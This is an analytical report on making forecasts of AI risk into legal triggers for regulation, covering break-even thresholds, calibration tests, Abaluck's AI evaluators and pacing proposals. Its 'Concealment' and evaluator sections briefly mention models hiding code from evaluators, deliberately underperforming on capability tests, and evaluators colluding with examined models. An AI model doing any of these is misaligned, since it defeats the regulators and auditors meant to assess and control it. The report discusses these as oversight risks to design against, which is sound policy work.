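According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters expected the chapter to apply to about five to 15 companies. The code names four risks that every developer must assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. If each company gave one estimate per risk, the AI Office would have 20 to 60 forecasts, enough to start looking for bias within a few years. These would be less informative than the same number of independent forecasts, because a general speed-up in AI would make many of them wrong at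 once.

A harder problem is that developers write the tiers, forecast when they will reach them and judge whether they have. A company could make its forecast come true by testing a model less thoroughly or changing the threshold for a tier. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, makes the broader objection that the AI Office has to enforce the law using definitions that partly come from the companies. The forecasters who predicted OpenAI's risk ratings for 2025 had the same difficulty.

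Outsiders can write versions of these questions too. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) asks when Anthropic will report that a system has reached the company's fourth risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The estimate, from only three forecasters, was October 2027. The outcome still depends on Anthropic's own report.

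The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is too early to tell whether the AI Office will treat a poor forecast as a sign of poor risk management.

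### Why some of these forecasts were easier to correct

The cases differ in who makes the forecast, how soon anyone can check it and what happens when it is wrong.

| | Biofuel quotas | Medicare board | Forecast-based aid | EU timeline estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | EPA, using EIA's estimate | Medicare's chief actuary | Weather and flood services | The developer |
| Effect of the forecast | Sets the quota | Requires savings | Releases money | No fixed effect |
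| Time until the outcome | About a year | About two years | Days or weeks | Unknown, often years |
| Method | Published with each quota | Partly fixed by law | Agreed in advance | Chosen by the developer |
| Role of courts | Cancelled the 2012 quota | Dismissed an early challenge | Little or none | Not yet tested |
| Correction | New or revised quota | New projection each year | Revised trigger | Yearly review |

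Using an independent forecaster removes a motive to shade the number, but the forecast can still be badly wrong, as EIA's was for biofuel. Checking the forecasts against frequent outcomes did more to expose that error than EIA's independence did. By the time of the lawsuit, EPA had predicted millions of gallons for two complete years and the industry had produced none.

Publishing the method mattered in the biofuel case because EPA said in the rule itself that it aimed to promote growth. If the agency had kept that reasoning private, its projection would have looked like an ordinary technical judgment, and the industry would have had a much weaker case.

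Judges also need a legal standard to apply. In the same ruling, the court let EPA keep its quota for the wider group of advanced biofuels without a numerical forecast of each fuel's supply, because Congress had asked for a number only for cellulosic fuel. The EU code calls for an estimate that a developer can "reasonably foresee" and justify, but it sets no standard of accuracy or neutrality, so a court could more easily fault a developer for giving no reasons than for giving a biased estimate of the date.

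Errors are easiest to reverse when the forecast controls only money. EPA could withdraw a quota after the year had ended, and African Risk Capacity could pay Malawi late, although the delay hurt people who needed food. If a model reaches a dangerous tier sooner than its developer forecast, and the developer releases it without the necessary safeguards, correcting the forecast later will not undo any harm the model has already caused.

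## Putting a forecast into a dangerous-capability threshold

Legislators could write a law on dangerous AI that imposes a duty once the forecast probability of harm passes a set value. They can calculate that value from the duty's cost, the size of the harm and the share of the risk that the duty removes. Checking the forecasts is much harder, because a regulator would need about 240 forecasting questions with known outcomes to tell a 1 percent risk from a 3 percent one. The recent proposals mostly deal with this by using forecasts only to help set other thresholds, or by testing forecasters on events more common than disasters.

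### The break-even probability

Suppose that a duty, such as stronger safeguards against misuse, costs C. Without the duty, there is a probability p of a disaster that does damage L, and the duty removes a share r of that risk. The duty is worth imposing when the expected saving exceeds the cost:

p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the trigger:

p* = C ÷ (r × L)

If the duty costs $2 billion, the disaster would do $200 billion of damage, and the duty halves the risk, the trigger is 2 ÷ (0.5 × 200), or 2 percent. Humanitarian agencies use the same rule to release money before floods, but they combine r and L into one number, the loss that early action would prevent.

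The cost and the probability must cover the same period. If the duty costs $2 billion a year, a regulator using quarterly forecasts should use a trigger of 0.5 percent, because three months of compliance costs $500 million.

L should be the average damage, which can be far higher than the typical damage. If nine disasters in ten would do $20 billion of damage and the tenth would do $1.82 trillion, the average is $200 billion. A legislature that used the typical figure would set the trigger at 20 percent instead of 2 percent. The rule also treats a 2 percent chance of losing $200 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $4 billion, so a government that wants insurance against ruin should choose a lower trigger.

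### Errors in the inputs

A legislature has to forecast C, r and L as well as p. If it overestimates the cost by a factor of two, it sets the trigger at 4 percent instead of 2 percent, and the duty begins too late. If it believes the duty removes half the risk when it removes only a quarter, it sets the trigger at 2 percent instead of 4 percent, and the duty begins too early.

Past errors were often larger than that. In Simpson's sample of 18 rules, cost forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the actual cost to about 11 times it. Errors of that size would put the trigger in this example between 0.4 and 22 percent. The American road safety agency overstated the effectiveness of air bags by a factor of three or more. If r were overstated threefold, the right trigger would be 6 percent instead of 2 percent. Agencies have tended to overestimate both costs and benefits. These errors push the trigger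 in opposite directions, but they did not reliably cancel out.

Legislators can calculate the expected loss from a poorly calibrated forecast. Suppose forecasters put the risk at 1 percent when it is really 3 percent. The duty doesn't begin, although it would have prevented $3 billion of expected harm for $2 billion, so the expected net loss is $1 billion. If forecasters instead put the risk at 3 percent when it is really 1 percent, the duty begins and the public pays $2 billion to prevent $1 billion of expected harm, which is also an expected net loss of $1 billion.

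A forecasting error matters only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of the trigger. A forecast of 10 percent when the truth is 30 percent does no damage here, because the duty begins either way. If the forecast is 1.9 percent and the truth is 2.1 percent, the decision is wrong, but the error costs only $100 million.

The law would also have to specify how to combine forecasts. The worried and sceptical groups' estimates of existential risk from AI had an ordinary average of about 10 percent and a geometric mean of about 1.5 percent, so a 2 percent trigger would start the duty only if the law used the ordinary average.

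### Telling 1 percent from 3 percent

A regulator can test forecasters by collecting many events to which they gave a 1 percent chance and counting how many happened. Suppose the regulator accepts a 5 percent chance of wrongly faulting sound forecasts and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting that the true rate is 3 percent. The usual approximation for the number of questions is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) ÷ (0.03 − 0.01)]² ≈ 236

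An exact calculation gives about 262 questions. With that many, the regulator would expect two or three events if the forecasts were right and about eight if the true rate were 3 percent. If six or more events occurred, it would conclude that the forecasts were too low.

The questions also have to be independent, and questions about AI rarely are. If they come in groups of ten, and outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the regulator needs about 450 questions instead of 236. No regulator can run this test on the disasters themselves, because several would have happened before it had enough evidence to reject the 1 percent forecast.

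*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluators could earn trust in their predictions about future models through a good track record, but that no such record existed at the time and there may be too few generations of models to build one before dangerous models arrive. Researchers have since begun to build a record of predicting benchmark scores, but they have hardly any record of predicting harm.

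### Risk thresholds as a guide to capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how other industries limit risk directly. American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's yearly risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

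Unlike the break-even trigger, these limits usually leave out the cost of the duty. Many industries partly correct for this by using two limits. An activity must stop if its risk is above the upper limit, whatever the cost. If the risk is between the two limits, firms must reduce it until the cost of reducing it further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

An AI company or its regulator could make a new risk forecast before each major decision, such as releasing a model, and compare it with a limit. Or it could make the forecast once and use it to choose a capability threshold. Researchers would decide how much risk is acceptable, trace the steps by which a model could contribute to harm, and work out what level of capability would push the risk over that limit. After that, the company would only have to test each model's capabilities.

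Koessler and colleagues prefer the second approach for now, because capability tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates. They would also let companies use risk estimates directly to "inform" decisions, but only as one factor among several. If the estimates became more reliable, Koessler and colleagues would give them more weight.

The argument for risk thresholds is that they directly limit the risk of harm, which is what the public cares about. They also let a company compare biological and cyber risks in the same units and spend its safety budget where it does the most good. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. However, a company that can't change the limit has more reason to underestimate the risk.

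The scope of a threshold can matter as much as its number. American regulators used to limit each of three dangers from rocket launches to 30 in a million, then replaced those limits with a single one of 100 in a million for the combined risk, which is nearly the same total. If they had applied the figure of 30 to the combined risk, the rule would have become three times as strict. An AI law would also have to specify whether a company counts the total risk or only the risk its model adds. If each company can treat its competitors' models as part of the background, every company might conclude that its own model adds very little risk.

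People also disagree about what risk is acceptable, and better forecasting can't settle that. Across the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite, the limit on the annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

### A common floor for AI companies

AI companies set their own capability thresholds, so whether a model triggers safeguards can depend on which company made it. In April 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-5.5 model "High" for cyber risk and added safeguards. According to Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 in a simulated attack but triggered no safeguards under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds for all companies and a shared way to measure them.

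For cyberattacks and biological weapons, their starting point is expected harm:

Expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The researchers calculate the model's contribution as the difference between this figure with AI and without it, then scale it by how widely the company releases the model. They estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public-access level to bring the added harm below $1 billion.

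Anterola and colleagues chose most of these inputs themselves for illustration, and they did not reduce the estimate to account for AI that helps defenders. Almost three quarters of the $68 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing. The $1 billion benchmark comes from California's SB 53, where it refers to a single incident, so a yearly total from millions of small frauds is not directly comparable. They acknowledge all this and don't use the dollar estimate to set the trigger.

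Their lowest cyber threshold is instead based on a test result. Safeguards begin when a model can complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. No model completed the attack before 2026, when GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten.

To avoid relying on one lucky success, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the interval they use, a single success meets this requirement, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent has a 40 percent chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and a 92 percent chance in 50. Requiring a minimum rate, such as a lower bound above 5 percent, would fix this.

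The researchers decline to set a working threshold for biological weapons. Cyber forecasts can draw on records of real attacks, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks, so nobody can check estimates of their success rate. The researchers divide an attack into six stages and multiply the stages' probabilities of success to get the probability that the whole attack succeeds. Doubling the probability for any stage doubles the overall probability, but improving a stage that already succeeds 80 percent of the time can raise the overall probability by at most a quarter. They therefore want experts to estimate how much AI helps with the hardest stages, such as obtaining and spreading the agent. No one has yet published suitable estimates.

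Their threshold for AI that speeds up AI research contains almost no forecast. A company crosses it if its models improve at five times the past trend for at least three months. OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold speed-up for "several months", while Anthropic's is a doubling, which the researchers take to last a year. If "several" means three, both imply an extra 12 months of progress at the past trend ((5 − 1) × 3 and (2 − 1) × 12). By this measure, Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times the trend, well short of five. The threshold's drawback is that it can only detect an acceleration that has already lasted three months.

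The table shows where the forecast enters under each approach. (The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an industry group, also calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk.)

| Approach | What starts the duty | Where the forecast enters |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Computation used in training | Legislators predict that more computation means more danger |
| Capability threshold | A test result | Whoever sets the level predicts that the capability will lead to harm |
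| Common cyber floor | Completing a simulated attack | Estimates of harm guide the safeguards, not the trigger |
| Common AI research floor | Progress at five times the trend | The choice of floor assumes that faster progress is riskier |
| Risk threshold or forecast trigger | An estimate of risk | Forecasters make a new estimate for each decision or period |

### Abaluck's AI evaluators

Abaluck's *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (June 2026) proposes starting oversight before anyone has demonstrated a dangerous capability. Capability thresholds may trigger oversight too late if a model has already become dangerous in a way that nobody measured. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI models as "evaluators" to continuously forecast the probability of disasters.

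The evaluators would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. They could also use prices from public prediction markets and from markets inside the companies, where employees would trade with company money. Because a rival's model would have access to a company's trade secrets, the evaluators would run on secure machines with no outgoing network connection. They would produce only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator.

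Each forecast needs a question as precise as a contract on a prediction market. Abaluck's example has five parts:

| Part of the question | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives the public access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards |
| Outcome | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Place | Anywhere in the world |
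| Causal role | Access to GPT-7 was necessary for the harm or contributed substantially to it |

The last part would be the hardest to resolve. After an epidemic, investigators might never learn which model the attackers used or whether they needed it. A regulator could make the question easier to settle by specifying in advance who would decide and what they should do if the evidence was unclear.

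The evaluators would first have to show that they can accurately forecast more frequent events, such as release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and security incidents short of disaster. Abaluck also suggests asking how much a new model could speed up the training of another. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made a small training program run about 52 times faster, compared with four times faster for a skilled human. If evaluators with inside information could not answer such questions more accurately than outsiders, there would be little reason to trust their forecasts of disasters.

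A high enough probability would lead to a pause in frontier development and a human audit. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period. Without this waiting period, a forecast that moved between 1.9 and 2.1 percent could stop and restart a company's development every week. But the rule doesn't guarantee that a pause will end, since the risk of resuming may not fall until someone finds a better safeguard.

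Abaluck doesn't set a trigger value, saying only that a 10 percent risk of extinction within a year would demand immediate action. The suggested way of combining risks, taking the largest, can seriously understate the total risk. Five independent risks of 1.9 percent each give a 9 percent chance of at least one disaster, yet none would reach a trigger of 2 percent. Asking evaluators for the probability of at least one disaster would avoid this problem.

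Abaluck assumed that the best human forecasters still beat the best models, and so wanted superforecasters to supplement the evaluators until the models caught up. Within weeks of the proposal, leading AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, and later in the year a team of bots matched professionals on Metaculus. These results weaken the case for waiting until models catch up, but they don't replace the proposed tests, because none of the forecasting questions involved reading a company's private research or estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

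### Monthly limits and speed limits

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a similar trigger that uses independent organisations instead of AI evaluators. Each organisation would have the same access as an employee and would estimate the risk from a company's planned work. The government would average the estimates and require companies to stay below a limit, such as a 1 percent existential risk per company per month.

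A monthly limit on risk doesn't cap the total risk. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months would together run a risk of about 42 percent. If the rule slowed development so that the same progress took 30 months, the total could reach about 60 percent. Delay makes people safer only if it lowers the monthly risk enough to make up for the extra months.

That depends on how much protection safety research produces, which corresponds to r in the break-even rule. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that must keep its monthly risk below a ceiling while reaching each stage of development no more than a year late. In the example, the most advanced model would carry 57 times the permitted risk without new safety knowledge. Halving that risk takes 2.9 months of research using all the company's computers, so reaching the ceiling takes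 at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than about 57 percent as productive as assumed, the company can't meet both the ceiling and the deadlines.

Gan also describes a policy under which the company can keep both promises, if safety research is at least about 21 percent more productive than that minimum. The company does safety research first and then develops its models at the usual speed. At that level of productivity, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The model shows what a guarantee depends on, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how large the risk is, because the 75 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Project's own judgments.

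In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) offer a different reason to slow down. People learn about a technology by using it more widely and by waiting to see what happens. In their model, wider use can't be undone, so waiting preserves the option to stop if bad news arrives. They study a regulator that can cap how far the technology advances by each date and revise the cap as it learns.

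They prove that this adaptive cap gives the regulator the best worst-case result when a company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm. The company can go slower than the cap allows, and will if its private information makes caution worthwhile. Of the rules with this guarantee, the cap is also the only one the regulator would never later want to replace. But the regulator still needs a forecast, because it has to set this speed limit using its own beliefs about the danger.

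### Checking forecasts of events that must not happen

Because disasters are rare, Abaluck proposes scoring evaluators on more common events. This would expose careless or overconfident evaluators, but it can't show that skill at forecasting common events carries over to disasters. Supporters can fairly reply that a fixed capability threshold also depends on an untested forecast. Legislators usually don't write that forecast down, whereas a stated forecast can at least be checked later.

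A forecast that triggers a duty can also make itself wrong. Suppose the risk is 3 percent without the duty and 1.5 percent with it, and the trigger is 2 percent. If forecasters say 3 percent, the duty begins and the risk falls to 1.5 percent. If they say 1.5 percent, the duty does not begin and the risk stays at 3 percent, so both forecasts are wrong. Regulators can avoid this by asking what the risk would be if they imposed no new duty, much as Abaluck's questions assume that current plans continue.

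This solution makes scoring harder, because the regulator has to cancel the question whenever it imposes the duty. It can then score only the forecasts below the trigger, so it could discover missed dangers but not false alarms. When forecasts are close to the trigger, the regulator could choose at random whether to impose a cheap duty, such as an extra round of tests, but it would be reckless to do this with a safeguard against mass death.

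### Concealment

A company that faces a pause has a strong reason to make its models look safe. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify companies' estimates and require outside assessors. They also suggest splitting a risk into steps and giving each step to a different assessor, which makes it harder for any one assessor to influence the final estimate.

Abaluck would go further and give the evaluators direct access, so companies would not write their own forecasts. Companies would have to keep records that auditors could check for completeness, and could lose their permission to train models or face criminal charges for deliberate concealment. They would not know which models were evaluating them. These measures would do more to stop companies from deleting records or making false statements than to stop employees from discussing risky work in person instead of writing it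 down.

The models might also hide code from the evaluators. Abaluck doubts that anyone can prevent this entirely and wants evaluators to allow for it in their forecasts. The AI Futures Project is more hopeful about models that deliberately do badly on tests of research ability. It proposes training them further on those tasks to reveal what they can do. At the same time, other AI systems would search the company's records for signs that the company taught the models to underperform.

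### Conditional forecasts and causes

Abaluck's evaluators would estimate the chance of disaster given that a company releases a model, which differs from the effect of releasing it. Suppose half of all models are safe, with a 0.2 percent risk of disaster if released, and half are dangerous, with a 6 percent risk. A company releases 90 percent of the safe ones and 10 percent of the dangerous ones. The average risk among the models it releases is then about 0.8 percent. Releasing every model would carry an average risk of 3.1 percent, so a regulator who relied on the 0.8 percent figure might wrongly conclude that release is fairly safe.

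Inside access reduces this problem, because evaluators can examine the model itself instead of inferring its safety from the company's decision. But it doesn't supply r, the share of the risk that the duty would remove. Abaluck accepts that forecasts with and without each policy would be more useful, but expects them to depend heavily on the policy's details. On this view, a high conditional forecast can show that some action is needed but not which one.

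Experiments can provide part of the missing evidence. The randomised laboratory trial with novices measured the effect of AI access by giving it to only half of them. Researchers could similarly test a safeguard by giving one group a model with it and another group the same model without it. They would still have to judge how far a difference in the laboratory would reduce disasters.

### Evaluators that make the same mistakes

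Abaluck wants several evaluators from different developers, mainly so that they can't collude with the model they are examining. Honest evaluators could still share an error if their developers trained them on similar data. If each pair of evaluators has errors with a correlation of ρ, then n of them are worth only

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. Ten evaluators with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.6. The regulator might see ten forecasts close to 1 percent and feel much more confident than it should.

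The regulator can estimate this correlation from frequent events and ignore agreement that adds no information. It can also include human experts and forecasters, who are less likely to make the same mistakes as the models, and publish the range of forecasts as well as the average. These steps won't correct an assumption that everyone shares, such as the belief, before the 1934 radiation limit, that a dose too small to burn the skin was safe.

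### Who answers for the forecast

If a forecast can stop work worth billions of dollars, companies will challenge it in court. Judges could review the biofuel projection because EPA had published its reasoning. Abaluck's sealed explanations would protect trade secrets, but a company could hardly dispute a pause without seeing the reasons for it. A court could examine the explanations in private and let the company respond to the parts that concern its own models.

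The AI Futures Project admits that companies would put pressure on risk assessors and that nobody could prove an assessor's judgment was biased. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. The group's simpler proposals are less open to abuse. One would require every company to devote at least 70 percent of its computing power to serving customers and 25 percent to published safety research. An auditor can check those shares more objectively than a probability, but the rule would restrict safe and dangerous research alike.

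In an August 2026 framework, the advocacy group ARI (2026) proposes that the government assign a verifier for each area of risk, so that companies can't choose a lenient one. The government would set the standards on a fixed cycle, and courts would promptly review any emergency order. A voluntary arrangement could start sooner, but according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a company can withdraw when stopping would be expensive. Lasting oversight would therefore need a statute with licences, mandatory reporting and penalties.

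A statute could also separate the forecast from the value judgment. Legislators would decide how much cost a given level of harm justifies, forecasters would supply only the probability, and courts would check that the method aimed at accuracy. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* supports at least the legislators' role, arguing that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules.

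### Weaker uses of a forecast

The break-even rule gives each response its own trigger, so a law need not use one threshold for all of them. The costs and effects in the table are invented. The larger harm is $10 trillion, roughly the value of a million lives at the figure American agencies use.

| Response | Cost | Share of risk removed | Trigger for a $200 billion harm | Trigger for a $10 trillion harm |
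|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tests | $20 million | 2% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Stronger safeguards | $2 billion | 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| One-year pause | $60 billion | 90% | 33% | 0.7% |

Each response should be judged by the risk it removes beyond the measures already in place. If safeguards have halved the original risk, a pause that brings the total reduction to 90 percent removes only another 40 percent of the original risk. For the smaller harm, the original risk would then have to be above 75 percent to justify the pause.

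A test is often worth paying for even if it doesn't prevent any harm itself. Suppose the forecast probability of the $200 billion harm is 1.5 percent, which is too low to trigger the safeguards. Experts think there is a one in four chance that the true risk is 6 percent and a three in four chance that it is zero, and a test could show which is right. If the risk is 6 percent, the safeguards would prevent $6 billion in expected harm and cost $2 billion, for a net gain of $4 billion. A one in four chance of that gain makes the test worth up to $1 billion.

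Koessler and colleagues describe several responses of this kind. If the risk estimate is high, the company could be required to inform its board or the regulator, which might have the power to veto a release. The company could also have to arrange deeper tests, perhaps by outsiders. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes giving companies an incentive to reallocate their resources in response to a threshold for automated AI research.

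Forecasts could also trigger reviews of the law itself. California could require officials to propose a new definition of a frontier model whenever forecasters saw at least a 30 percent chance that a model below the law's compute threshold would match the best model above it within a year. The forecast could be checked within that year, and a false alarm would use only some staff time. Sarma and colleagues suggest observable events for the same purpose, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI systems doing more than half of AI research.

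Some automatic triggers don't require case-by-case forecasts. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts the rules that make banks hold more capital when they take more risk. A formula would automatically require stronger safeguards from a company whose models were growing faster, based on its computing power, hours of adversarial testing and the robustness of its models' alignment. A company could predict its duties more easily than under a forecast trigger, but whoever wrote the formula would still have to predict how those measures relate to danger.

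One advantage of a binding trigger over these weaker uses is that officials can't ignore it when acting is inconvenient. Legislators could keep some of that pressure by requiring the regulator either to act on a high forecast or to publish its reasons for not acting. They could also let a high forecast create a presumption that the duty applies, which the company could try to rebut. The EU already uses a similar presumption for models above its compute threshold.

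The regulator could start by publishing forecasts with no legal effect and scoring them. If it asked 20 independent questions each quarter about events with around a 1 percent chance of happening, it would have 240 results after three years. The law could make the trigger binding only if the forecasters passed a calibration test set in advance. Until then, a fixed capability threshold could stay in force so that companies still had safeguards while the regulator gathered evidence.
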